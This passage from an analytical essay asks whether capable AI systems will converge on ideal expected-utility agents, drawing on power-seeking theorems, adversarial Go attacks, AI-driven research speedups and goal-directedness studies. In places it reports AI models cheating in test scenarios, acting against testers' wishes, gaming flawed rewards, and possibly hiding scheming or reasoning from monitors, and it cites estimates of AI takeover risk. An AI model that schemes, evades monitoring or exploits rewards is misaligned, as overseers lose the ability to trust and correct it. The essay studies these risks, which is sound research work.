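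Bellot and colleagues then allow for imperfect maximizers, which reliably reject an option only if another beats it by more than some amount λ. The observer's test is the same, except that the guaranteed advantage must exceed λ instead of 0. If the success rates stayed the same and a fraction *p* of patients naturally had the right blood pressure, the guaranteed advantage of treatment 1 would be 1.5*p* − 1. An observer could rule out treatment 0 for a perfect maximizer once *p* passed 67%, and for one with a λ of 0.1 once *p* passed 73%.

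Imperfect maximization therefore weakens the observer's predictions only slightly here, but not knowing the agent's beliefs weakens them a great deal. In one calculation, the guaranteed advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.55 if the AI's beliefs about the training environment may also be slightly wrong. If the AI learns that the environment has changed in some unspecified way, its past behavior rules out no decision. Watching the agent in several environments helps, because fewer internal models fit everything it has done. But the tests become weak in situations unlike those in training, which is where forecasters need them.

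These results also assume that the agent's shortfall is at most λ in every situation. An average score doesn't guarantee that.

### Conclusions that need perfection

Some deductions about ideal agents fail as soon as the agents are slightly imperfect. One, mentioned earlier, is that players without limits defect in every round of a fixed-length prisoner's dilemma. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Suppose there are 100 rounds, and that each player gets 2 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Perfect players then get 100 points each.

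Now suppose that both players cooperate until the other defects, and defect from then on. Each gets 200 points. The best reply to this strategy is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 201. Each player is therefore within half a percent of the best reply, so players who accept a loss that small can cooperate in all 100 rounds. The argument for defecting has 100 steps, and each step assumes perfect play in all the later rounds.

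The case for seeking power doesn't have this structure when the gains from power are large. Tarsney notes that expected utility changes continuously with an agent's options, so the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is nearly as attractive as absolute power. A slightly imperfect maximizer would usually still want such power, unless its prospects were already very good or it would lose a lot by trying.

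His strongest theorem is more fragile. It implies that an expected utility maximizer is almost certain to choose an option that expands its possibilities in every direction, however slightly. If extra money would raise its chance of success from 50% to 50.1%, an exact maximizer takes the money, but an agent with a margin of 0.01 may not. If the money would raise the chance to 95%, the same agent would turn it down only if it valued success barely more than failure.

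How much power an agent can get matters as much as how rational it is. Tarsney expects his results to be informative about AI systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. But he thinks they may be of little use for predicting what AI systems will do in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent may want.

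## Will the AI systems that matter most arrive far from the ideal?

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the highest efficiency any heat engine can reach. With a boiler at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 1 − 313/373, or about 16%, with temperatures in kelvin. James Watt's engines, which had been driving mills since the 1780s, turned roughly 3% of the heat from their coal into work. Later engines came much closer to Carnot's limit, but the early ones had already changed the world, and nobody could have used the limit to predict which boilers would explode.

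Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, whose history shows how such a theory could be right about the far future and still miss the events that people want to forecast. Transformative AI is AI that affects society as much as the industrial revolution did. If the first transformative systems are far from the ideal, as Watt's engines were, the limit reply could be true of all their successors but of little use for understanding the period that determines what happens to us.

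### Failing before the interesting part

Yudkowsky describes a closely related mistake in his 2021 dialogue with Ngo. According to his "Law of Earlier Failure," people like to imagine failing at the most interesting part of a problem, but they usually fail earlier, at one of many boring points. For example, a company might plan how to serve a million users and then go under because it can't hire enough programmers to build its app. Its plans for serving them may have been excellent, but it never reached the point of needing them.

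Yudkowsky thought he had made a related error with his argument about self-improvement. He had used it in 2008 against the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that AI would advance very quickly. But progress weakened Hanson's case earlier and for a more mundane reason, which was that developers applied thousands of specialized chips to neural networks. In Yudkowsky's words, "other things were also true and those things happened first". He added that if he was wrong about anything else, he might well be wrong in a similar way.

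Consequentialist cognition could be the next case. Yudkowsky granted that another surprising revolution might come before AGI, but he warned against counting on a particular one that happens to make things safe. He compared this to expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matched. That is a good answer to someone who uses the law as a reason for optimism, but it doesn't help the forecast, since a surprise could also bring a danger that ideal-agent theory doesn't describe.

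Soares, who joined the conversation, thought it mattered a lot whether there would be a "longish regime" in which researchers could study AI before it had the frightening kind of reasoning. Ngo asked how governments might behave if the world first went through a century's worth of change in a decade. Yudkowsky didn't expect anything remotely like that to happen. If he was right, there would be no long intermediate period in which the theory of ideal agents failed to describe AI.

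### Good enough to do research

Two objections posted under Ruthenis's essay, *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, describe what such a middle period might look like. One commenter imagined AI systems with the same abilities and weaknesses as people, but cheap and 100 times as fast. Each copy would do a century of thinking in a year, and well-aligned copies could far exceed all existing work on AI safety in that time. The commenter admitted that real systems won't match human abilities so exactly, and that human-level systems might have dangerous aims. Another participant replied that Ruthenis's argument still applies to systems of human ability if they can plot. That seems right, but the argument then relies on what we know about people, who can be dangerous while being far from ideal agents.

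The other objection was that a strong agent might be able to plan only in readable text. Ruthenis answered that the idea of a system able to automate all research but unable to reason about consequences isn't coherent. The commenter basically agreed, and explained that the whole system would reason about consequences, but only by writing its reasoning out. Ruthenis conceded that this was conceivable, but he expected it to take so much computing power that developers would reach AGI with a new architecture first. He based this partly on the repeated failures of AutoGPT, a 2023 program that made a language model prompt itself.

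The commenter was closer to right about how AI would progress. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, could handle tasks that take people at least 16 hours. It also describes a benchmark in which an AI has to use a published paper's code and data to reproduce the paper's results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

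Models' written reasoning may not stay readable. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article about Kaplan's post on measuring capability, reports that OpenAI's models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their perplexity falls. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became somewhat less readable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. Kaplan responds that AI systems that monitor other models can improve at the same pace. Readability affects how easily people can catch a system that is planning something harmful, but ideal-agent theory doesn't address it, because AIXI's formula specifies only which actions the agent takes.

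### The forecast three years later

Ruthenis predicted in 2023 that language models would not produce "stellar scientific discoveries where they autonomously invent whole new fields" or revolutionize technology. The first part of that prediction has failed badly. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reports that an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main results hadn't advanced for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000, though OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In the fall of 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

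The part about inventing new fields has held up better. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* finds no conceptually new theories or structures from AI so far, though its authors are confident that these will come, and guess that it will be sooner rather than later.

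Patel responds that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without having these abilities. He also thinks their absence matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, and an idea like group theory gives them more of it than a long list of proved conjectures. AI developers mostly want a recipe that makes training cheaper or a model smarter, and are happy to find it by trying combinations of known ideas. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. According to Patel, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

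Ruthenis could reply that he forecast limits on language models only for the training methods of the time, and that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning changed those methods substantially. Developers would then have removed the limits just as he said they would. But he was still making the forecast in September 2025, about a year after reasoning models went on sale, so he evidently didn't think this change had removed them.

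### One limit or two?

Ruthenis also claimed that the same limitation kept language models safe and kept them from being brilliant. They have since become far more capable, so either they have lost that source of safety or their safety never came from that limitation.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 favors the first reading, since OpenAI's models pursued an outcome through many steps against the wishes of the people running the test. Some other evidence fits the second reading better. 机器之心 reports on an automated search for misaligned behavior in four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67 (lower is better). The models that started from larger and stronger base models behaved better. Kaplan thinks a smarter base model generalizes better from alignment training,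 and he attributes some recent misbehavior to flaws in particular reinforcement learning tasks among the thousands that Anthropic runs.

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and one reason for caution is that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be being tested. Ruthenis had warned that a scheming AI would know to hide its scheming from people, so we would also expect a better schemer to score low. Still, I know of no version of the single-limit claim that explains why AI agents of similar ability cheat at such different rates in Gray Swan's scenarios. How developers train a model seems to affect its behavior separately from its capability.

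Risk can grow with capability even if a model's aims don't get worse. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons to expect risk to grow. More capable systems may be better at reasoning that people can't read, which makes hidden bad aims more likely. People will also use these systems more and supervise them less, and the systems will be better at causing trouble if they try. Only the first reason concerns how the system thinks. A company may let a system run thousands of experiments unsupervised because it is useful, whether or not it resembles an expected utility maximizer.

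Redwood's essay estimates that, without special precautions, AI that triples the speed of AI research poses a danger equivalent to a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. The figure is about 5% for AI that speeds up research tenfold and 25% for AI just capable enough to automate it completely. These are one researcher's guesses, and the essay calls them very uncertain. But by these estimates, the danger rises a hundredfold by the time AI can replace human researchers, who are themselves far from optimal.

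### Superhuman Go and a simple trap

The board game Go is a good test of whether a system better than every human at something must be close to perfect at it, because researchers can build an opponent solely to find a program's weaknesses.

*KataGo* is a freely available program that plays Go better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary was still a weak Go player that human amateurs could beat. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's, and then to surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger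 until it was too late to save the ring.

A program like KataGo plays better with more "visits", which are roughly the positions it examines before each move. With one visit, it chooses moves without looking ahead, and the adversary won all 1,048 games. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is far stronger than any human, but the adversary still won 973 games out of 1,000.

KataGo's developer then trained it on positions from such attacks. The old adversary now won only 118 of 2,000 games when the new network played without searching ahead, and none of 400 when it searched. But after some further training the adversary was winning again, with the ring merely moved from the corner of the board to the middle of one side. It beat KataGo in a game where KataGo used 100,000 visits per move.

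*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested KataGo again after its developer had added more of these positions to the training data. A new adversary, which aimed for a larger, oblong ring, won 56% of its games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The researchers concluded that the extra training makes attacks harder and may narrow their range, but hasn't removed the weakness.

A perfect player would never lose a winning position against any opponent. So against this adversary, KataGo did about as badly as a player can, even though it would easily have beaten any human professional in an ordinary game. Its average results against normal opponents didn't reveal this weakness, for the same reason that a small average loss puts no useful bound on behavior in rare situations.

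The results give the limit reply some support too. Adversaries win less often as KataGo searches more, so extra computation does move it toward perfect play. KataGo also can't learn from its defeats, because its network stays the same from game to game, whereas a more general AI might notice after repeated losses to the same trick that something was wrong. But KataGo needed only modest search to surpass every human, and it still lost more than half the time after being trained against the trick and given sixteen times the search it had used when it lost 973 games. If other abilities are similar, AI could become much better than people at many things that matter while large gaps remain between it and the ideal.

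### How long before better successors?

A defender can accept all of this and reply that the imperfect systems won't matter for long, because they will soon build successors closer to the ideal. Yudkowsky's argument about self-improvement was always about this stage.

There is some evidence that the process has begun. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and that most of the speedup was probably due to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives METR's tentative figure for AI's share as 80%. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders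 can't check the reasoning.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's progress on a combined index of benchmarks roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may just have benefited from the same training method later. METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025, which leaves some room for this explanation.

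Progress also depends less on larger training runs than many people had assumed. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, it would fall 216-fold in three years. The pace may have increased. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's measure of how well its models predict text has improved about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025, though overall capability scores haven't accelerated nearly as much.

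Better algorithms bring a system closer to the best program its hardware can run, but as the mail sorter showed, that program may be quite unlike an unlimited agent. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments, make training data and do reinforcement learning.

Forecasters disagree about how far AI progress can go on a fixed supply of computers. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20% chance that an explosion of progress produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts the same chance above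 50%. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless developers slow down.

Erdil mainly doubts that smarter AI can keep finding better algorithms without more hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines one reason for that doubt, which is that some algorithms give large gains only in large training runs. In an example with invented numbers, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Part of what looks like progress in algorithms would then depend on growing hardware, and would stop if hardware stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect is real but small, because companies probably measure their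 progress every few months, and their hardware doesn't grow much in that time.

I would not put much weight on any single date, but recent forecasts have tended to underestimate progress. Planned Obsolescence made its forecast for software tasks in mid-January 2026 and judged it clearly too conservative by early March.

Even on Patel's timetable, the systems that first take over AI research will be descendants of today's models and about as skilled as good human researchers. They will choose much of the data, tasks and rewards used to train their successors. If one of them overlooks a flawed reward among thousands of training tasks, its successor may learn the wrong aim from it and pursue that aim far more competently than its builder could.

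## Can the theory be tested before such systems exist, and what would settle the matter?

Once AI systems train their own successors, it may be too late to discover that a forecast about them was wrong. Defenders of ideal-agent theory therefore need evidence from systems that already exist. In their 2021 dialogue, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether there is any. Ngo asked for a successful prediction that someone had derived from expected utility theory in advance. Yudkowsky offered none that satisfied Ngo, and thought he was asking for the wrong kind of evidence.

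### The request for an advance prediction

Ngo began by asking whether the theory's successes in economics were good evidence for it. Yudkowsky considered the Apollo program much deeper evidence. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to get around the savanna, where nothing rewarded building rockets, yet their descendants went to the moon. He concluded that people must have some general ability to work out which actions lead to an outcome. Ngo replied that he wanted successful predictions, not things the theory could explain.

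Yudkowsky said theories of the mind rarely make new predictions, because people usually know the results already from common sense. Evolutionary psychology, for example, implies that people will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. Everyone already knew that people enjoy orgasms, but no other theory of the mind specifically implies it. If evolution hadn't shaped our minds, we might just as easily have wanted to roll down hills. Yudkowsky thought the implications of expected utility were similarly familiar. It implies that people want some things more than others, think some things likelier than others, and combine the two when they choose. It also implies that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making it.

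Ngo agreed that old facts can support a theory, but he worried that people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits facts they already knew. He thought the only reliable protection was a prediction that could have failed. He also expected a deep theory to be useful in places nobody had thought of, as probability theory is in explaining, through the central limit theorem, why sums of many small independent influences follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky answered that he could then count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success, but this seemed too easy to him because it wouldn't show that AI systems contain anything similar. He added that we have only two major examples of general optimizers, natural selection and human beings, and have already seen what both can do. He thought we should still work out what is probably true from the limited evidence we have.

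Old facts can be strong evidence for a theory, depending on how probable its rivals make them. If a theory makes an observation certain and its rival gives it a 90% chance, the observation raises the odds in the theory's favor by a factor of only 1.1. If the rival gives it a 1% chance, the factor is 100. The moon landing is therefore strong evidence against the view that people have only fixed habits suited to the savanna. It is hardly evidence against the view that people have limited minds and plan when planning is useful, because such people could also build rockets. Some 400,000 people worked on Apollo, and many of them would surely have broken the independence axiom if shown Allais's lotteries. Their work took a great deal of consequentialist cognition, but it did not require any of them to have a single consistent utility function.

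Yudkowsky made one advance prediction about AI. He predicted that if developers train a large network until it starts solving many novel problems, it will tend to give weights to features of outcomes and to the ways the future might go. By default, it will roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources among competing plans. Nobody could check this in 2021, but researchers can at least start checking it now that AI has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

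*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) describes a small test of this kind. The researchers offered models contracts and compared the models' decisions with their own estimates of their chances of success. If a contract pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure, a risk-neutral model should accept whenever it thinks it is more likely to succeed than fail. The utility functions fitted to these decisions all rose with money, as they should. The models seemed to become less risk-averse when they were in debt, a pattern also found in studies of people. This fits the "roughly" in Yudkowsky's prediction. But the models had to state a probability, and they may not use one when nobody asks for it.

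### Bacteria that don't waste energy

John Wentworth, who later proved the toy theorem about final states, answered Ngo's request with a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium needs energy, amino acids and fats for its membrane, and it can often convert one substance into another and back. Running both conversions at once would waste energy, so we would expect the cell to switch one off. Wentworth extended this to the whole network of reactions. At any given time, we should be able to assign a value to each substance such that the cell suppresses every reaction that uses up more value than it produces.

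Suppose a cell can turn A into B, B into C, and C into A, and each step uses one unit of energy. For all three reactions to be worthwhile, B must be worth at least as much as A plus the energy, C at least as much as B plus the energy, and A at least as much as C plus the energy. Added together, these conditions imply that three units of energy are worth nothing or less. That is impossible for a cell that needs energy, so at least one reaction should be off. If all three ran, the cell would use energy only to end up back at A, like the traveler taking taxi rides.

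Wentworth also sketched a prediction about the probabilities implied by how organisms store resources. Suppose fat is worth 10 to an animal in a famine and 2 in a time of plenty, and the animal's behavior shows that it values fat at 4 today. The implied chance of famine is 1/4, because 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 2 = 4. Another stored resource, worth 6 in a famine and 2 in plenty, should then be worth 3 today. If the animal's behavior showed that it valued this resource at 5, no single probability of famine would fit both values.

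Wentworth made these predictions without knowing of any data on whether they hold. He expected exceptions, because cells also spend energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly to changes. A skeptic objected that allowing exceptions seemed to protect the theory from any failure. Wentworth answered that where a cell seems to waste energy, biologists should find that the waste does something useful, and if they look and find nothing, that would count heavily against the theory. Brown fat cells, for example, pump protons across a membrane and let them leak straight back, which seems pointless but keeps the animal warm.

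Another participant compared this with how physicists treat the Carnot limit. A physicist shown an engine that seemed to exceed the limit would look for a hidden source of energy before doubting thermodynamics, though enough such engines would eventually change the physicist's mind. The limit also applies only to heat engines, so an electric motor that exceeds it does not refute it.

The comparison with thermodynamics is too generous to utility theory. Physicists can measure all the energy that enters an engine, but a biologist can nearly always suggest another purpose for a reaction that seems wasteful. Yudkowsky claimed less certainty about AI than about thermodynamics. He would dismiss a perpetual motion machine without discussion, but about AI he says only how things look to him and that people should watch for surprises.

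Biologists could make Wentworth's prediction stricter by agreeing beforehand on what would count as useless. For example, they could disable a seemingly wasteful cycle by mutation and grow the bacteria under many conditions like those the species evolved in. If the mutants grew at least as well in all of them, the cycle would count as useless and the prediction would have failed.

If an AI system passed such a test, that would still prove less than defenders of the limit reply need, because even a roundworm can pass a similar one. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* describes an experiment in which worms could feed from either of two streams of bacteria, one of them a better food. The researchers diluted the foods by different amounts, so that a worm had to pump more to swallow the same amount of the more diluted food. The worms' intake of the better food changed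 steadily in one direction as the relative dilution changed, which the researchers take to rule out inconsistent choices. If a worm with 302 neurons can act as if it maximized utility when choosing food, an AI system that does the same in one kind of choice needn't be close to an ideal agent in general.

The theory behind AIXI has had a modest success. One researcher predicted that language models, without special training, would be fairly good at predicting data drawn from the universal prior, and reports that they apparently are. But this result is about prediction and gives little evidence of how such a system would choose.

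### The charge that nothing could count against it

Four years after the dialogue, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the startup Mechanize, made a harsher version of Ngo's complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They were responding to the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training will give AI systems aims very different from human ones. That claim is separate from the limit reply, but the objection applies to both.

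Barnett and colleagues argue that a forecast about superintelligence is credible only if it follows from a theory with evidence behind it. They don't require that evidence to include an actual hostile superintelligence, but they call a theory with no testable implications for earlier systems "functionally unfalsifiable". They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of finding every new observation compatible with their views after the fact. They compare the suggestion that friendly AI systems may have hidden motives to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Nothing rules out such a plot, they say, but it isn't plausible without specific evidence.

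A reader signing as S.K. replied that no existing AI model could take over or survive without people, so a model that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. If so, both sides should expect to see no attempts, and the lack of them supports neither side. A commenter in the online discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argued that logical arguments are evidence too. Some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable, and when researchers demonstrate one in a weaker model, people dismiss the demonstration as artificial.

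Others have replied that whether the theory is falsifiable depends on whom one is arguing with. People who feared AI long ago said that it would become general and act on its own, which many others doubted. But some optimists expected the same and thought it would turn out well, and no observation made before the outcome can decide between them and the pessimists. This is a fair answer to the charge that only the pessimists are avoiding tests, but it doesn't justify great confidence. MIRI's *The Problem* says that its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. A claim that nobody can check yet may well be true, but such a high estimate needs more support than the fact that nobody has refuted the claim so far.

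People also dispute whether the pessimists' successful predictions were new. Some credit MIRI with foreseeing that AI systems would exploit flaws in their rewards, but a commenter in the same discussion pointed out that researchers had already seen this happen. In a 1998 paper, a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding toward a goal and not penalized for riding away, so it rode in circles. In 2004, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to drive back and forth along one straight stretch. These researchers noticed the problem without a theory of ideal agents, so later cases of it don't favor that theory over ordinary experience with reinforcement learning.

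*The Problem* makes a prediction about current systems. MIRI expects AI to appear more goal-oriented as it gets better at long tasks, and cites OpenAI's o1, which planned more and was more tenacious than earlier models. Like Soares's version of the claim, this is nearly true by definition. But MIRI also expects the same persistence to make an AI resist interference, and researchers can measure both traits in the same models. If the models that overcome the most obstacles in their work are no more likely than others to resist an instruction to stop, MIRI's account of why AI would resist will be in doubt long before superintelligence exists.

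Critics who call the theory "unfalsifiable" may be making any of three complaints, which need different answers. One is that the theory has made no successful advance predictions. Its record is thin, and until defenders improve it by making successful predictions, we should be less confident in the theory, but we should not conclude that it is false.

The objection that the theory could never make a prediction is right only about the version in which any behavior counts as maximizing some utility function. Once we specify that only the city and the money matter to the traveler, the taxi rides contradict the theory, and so would the behavior of an AI system that kept paying for them.

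Moving the threshold after each failure is a fault of the people using the theory. A defender who excuses every incoherent model as not yet capable enough makes the claim circular. Critics can move the threshold too, first denying that networks plan, then saying that the plans are short, then that they are long but not really the network's own. Both sides can avoid this by naming the measure and the threshold before they see the results.

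### Measuring goal-directedness

An AI agent may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't fully try. A test that can't tell these apart will confuse the growth of ability with the growth of goal-directed behavior. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

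$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c} \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

The model's average score is 𝔼[*R*π], and π₀ is choosing at random. The maximum is the best average score among all agents with the same relevant abilities, *c*. A value of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, even if it did the task badly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

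In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of five blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure it as often as it liked, but each measurement was off by about 10%. On average, two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm, and the two tallest of five make one of 17.5 cm. Suppose we test how well a model measures when that is its only job, and predict from the result that it should be able to build a tower of 17.2 cm. If it builds one of only 16.3 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.3 − 15)/(17.2 − 15), or about 0.6.

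Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most scored below 1, usually because they measured too little. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but moved on after measuring each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. The length of the larger tasks' text didn't explain the shortfall.

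Models that were more goal-directed in one task tended to be so in the others, which suggests a lasting trait. The trait was not closely related to ability. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a tower as instructed, but no better than other models when they also had to plan it. This helps test the limit reply, because researchers can now check whether goal-directedness rises with ability instead of assuming that it does.

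The benchmark in this formula resembles bounded optimality, since it is the best performance possible for a model with given abilities rather than for an unlimited agent. But it includes no penalty for taking more measurements. A model that has learned in training to finish quickly may sensibly give up some accuracy to save time, and Everitt and colleagues grant that such background aims could lower its score. All the tasks used blocks, and the researchers couldn't systematically test models that reason at length before answering, because these models often invented the environment's responses. The measure also covers only goals stated in the prompt, so a model with perfect scores might pursue any goal it was given and have none of its own.

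Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked inside the model. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to walk through a grid to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, as expected of an agent that cares only about reaching the goal. When a locked door stood in the way, the model always fetched the key. But when there was a key and no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

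They then trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one, so some mistakes may come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of purpose. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because two of the four directions in an open grid usually lead toward the goal, so even a random map would make many wrong moves look right. Using the activity after the model had reasoned, they could predict its next move 66% of the time, against 25% by chance. They could predict the first five moves together only 7% of the time at best, against 0.1% by chance. Changing the activity in a single layer didn't reliably change the model's choices, so they haven't established that the model acts on the map they found.

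### What the rival views predict

Three views predict different results for experiments that researchers can run now: the limit reply, bounded optimality, and the critics' view that even very capable systems will remain bundles of context-dependent habits.

| Test | Convergence to expected utility | Bounded optimality | Lasting context-dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence against independently measured ability | Inconsistent choices become rare in every kind of question | They become rare where they are costly and remain where they are cheap | They remain common whenever the form of the question changes |
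| Cost of exploiting a model as it grows | Losses shrink toward zero, even against a stronger exploiter | Losses shrink, then level off if the exploiter grows too | Simple tricks keep working, and fixing one leaves others |
| Goals kept across contexts and under new options | One ranking of outcomes explains old and new choices | Goals are stable in familiar kinds of work and less so elsewhere | Recent events and wording often override the goal |
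| Internal planning | Many tasks share one way of valuing outcomes | Planning appears where it is worth the computation | Plans are local, with no shared way of valuing outcomes |
| Longer and more varied training | Both make choices more consistent, even on unrelated tasks | Variety favors general methods, while long training on narrow tasks favors special tricks | Consistency improves mainly on the kinds of task in training |

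Researchers should settle the details before they begin testing, because each view can otherwise be made to fit almost any result. Nearly every program is optimal under some imaginable set of penalties, so a defender of bounded optimality has to say beforehand which inconsistencies carry only a small penalty. Someone who expects lasting context-dependence has to say how much consistency would count against that view, because no real agent is perfectly consistent.

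How coherent current models appear depends on how they are tested. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted 94% of their other choices between outcomes of the same kind, but the preferences didn't affect the models' behavior the way incentives should. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models were coherent about the economic content of their options but also sensitive to features that should make no difference.

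In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge what a person would pay. If the person would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, they should be indifferent between the lamp and the clock plus $10. The models' answers didn't fit this pattern, and Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarize those answers. The judgments were about someone else's preferences, so they aren't direct evidence of the models' own.

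A fair test would put the same questions to each model in three forms, as choices, prices and actions, and compare the results with a separate measure of the model's ability. Suppose that models able to do an hour's work reverse 20% of their choices when the form changes, and models able to do a day's work reverse 10%. Defenders of convergence might expect 5% from the next generation, while someone who thinks the remaining reversals don't hurt a model's performance might expect 8%. With 1,000 questions, the random error in each rate would be less than one percentage point, small enough to distinguish the two predictions. A steady fall across several developers' models should make critics take convergence more seriously. If the rate levels off while ability keeps growing, defenders should stop saying that more capability will remove the remaining reversals.

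*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results of such tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, and that passing one isn't evidence of a stable utility function. Success in a single test format therefore shouldn't convince anyone that a model has such a function.

To test exploitation, researchers could give each model $1,000 and let an automated trader make it 1,000 offers. Almost everyone expects losses to shrink if the trader stays the same while the models improve, so we would learn little from that result. A more informative test would train a new and stronger trader against each new model, as researchers did with the adversaries that beat KataGo. If losses still approached zero, that would be good evidence for convergence. If a weak trader could always find a simple trick that worked, critics would have shown that the Go result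 wasn't peculiar to Go. If losses leveled off only against a trader of similar strength, that would favor bounded optimality.

Researchers can test whether a goal lasts by changing an agent's circumstances. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes agents that were told to pursue low emissions and then had to switch to maximizing profit. Most models recognized the new goal but failed to stick to it. They drifted more when the first phase lasted 32 steps than when it lasted 16, which suggests that their past behavior was pulling them back toward the first goal. In the longer version, only GPT-5.1 consistently settled into the new goal within ten steps. In a related test, GPT and Gemini models stuck to a new goal much better than standard Qwen and Claude models.

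For now, these results favor the critics. The limit reply would gain support if the drift disappeared in later models whose developers hadn't specifically trained against it. Following changed instructions is also different from having a goal of one's own. A system with a deeply held aim might do badly on this test because it refused to switch, so researchers would have to check whether it returned to the same aim in situations with different histories. They should also add new options, such as a tool that makes cheating easy. A model that chose honest work when cheating was hard may have preferred honesty or only been avoiding the effort, and its choice once it had the tool would show which.

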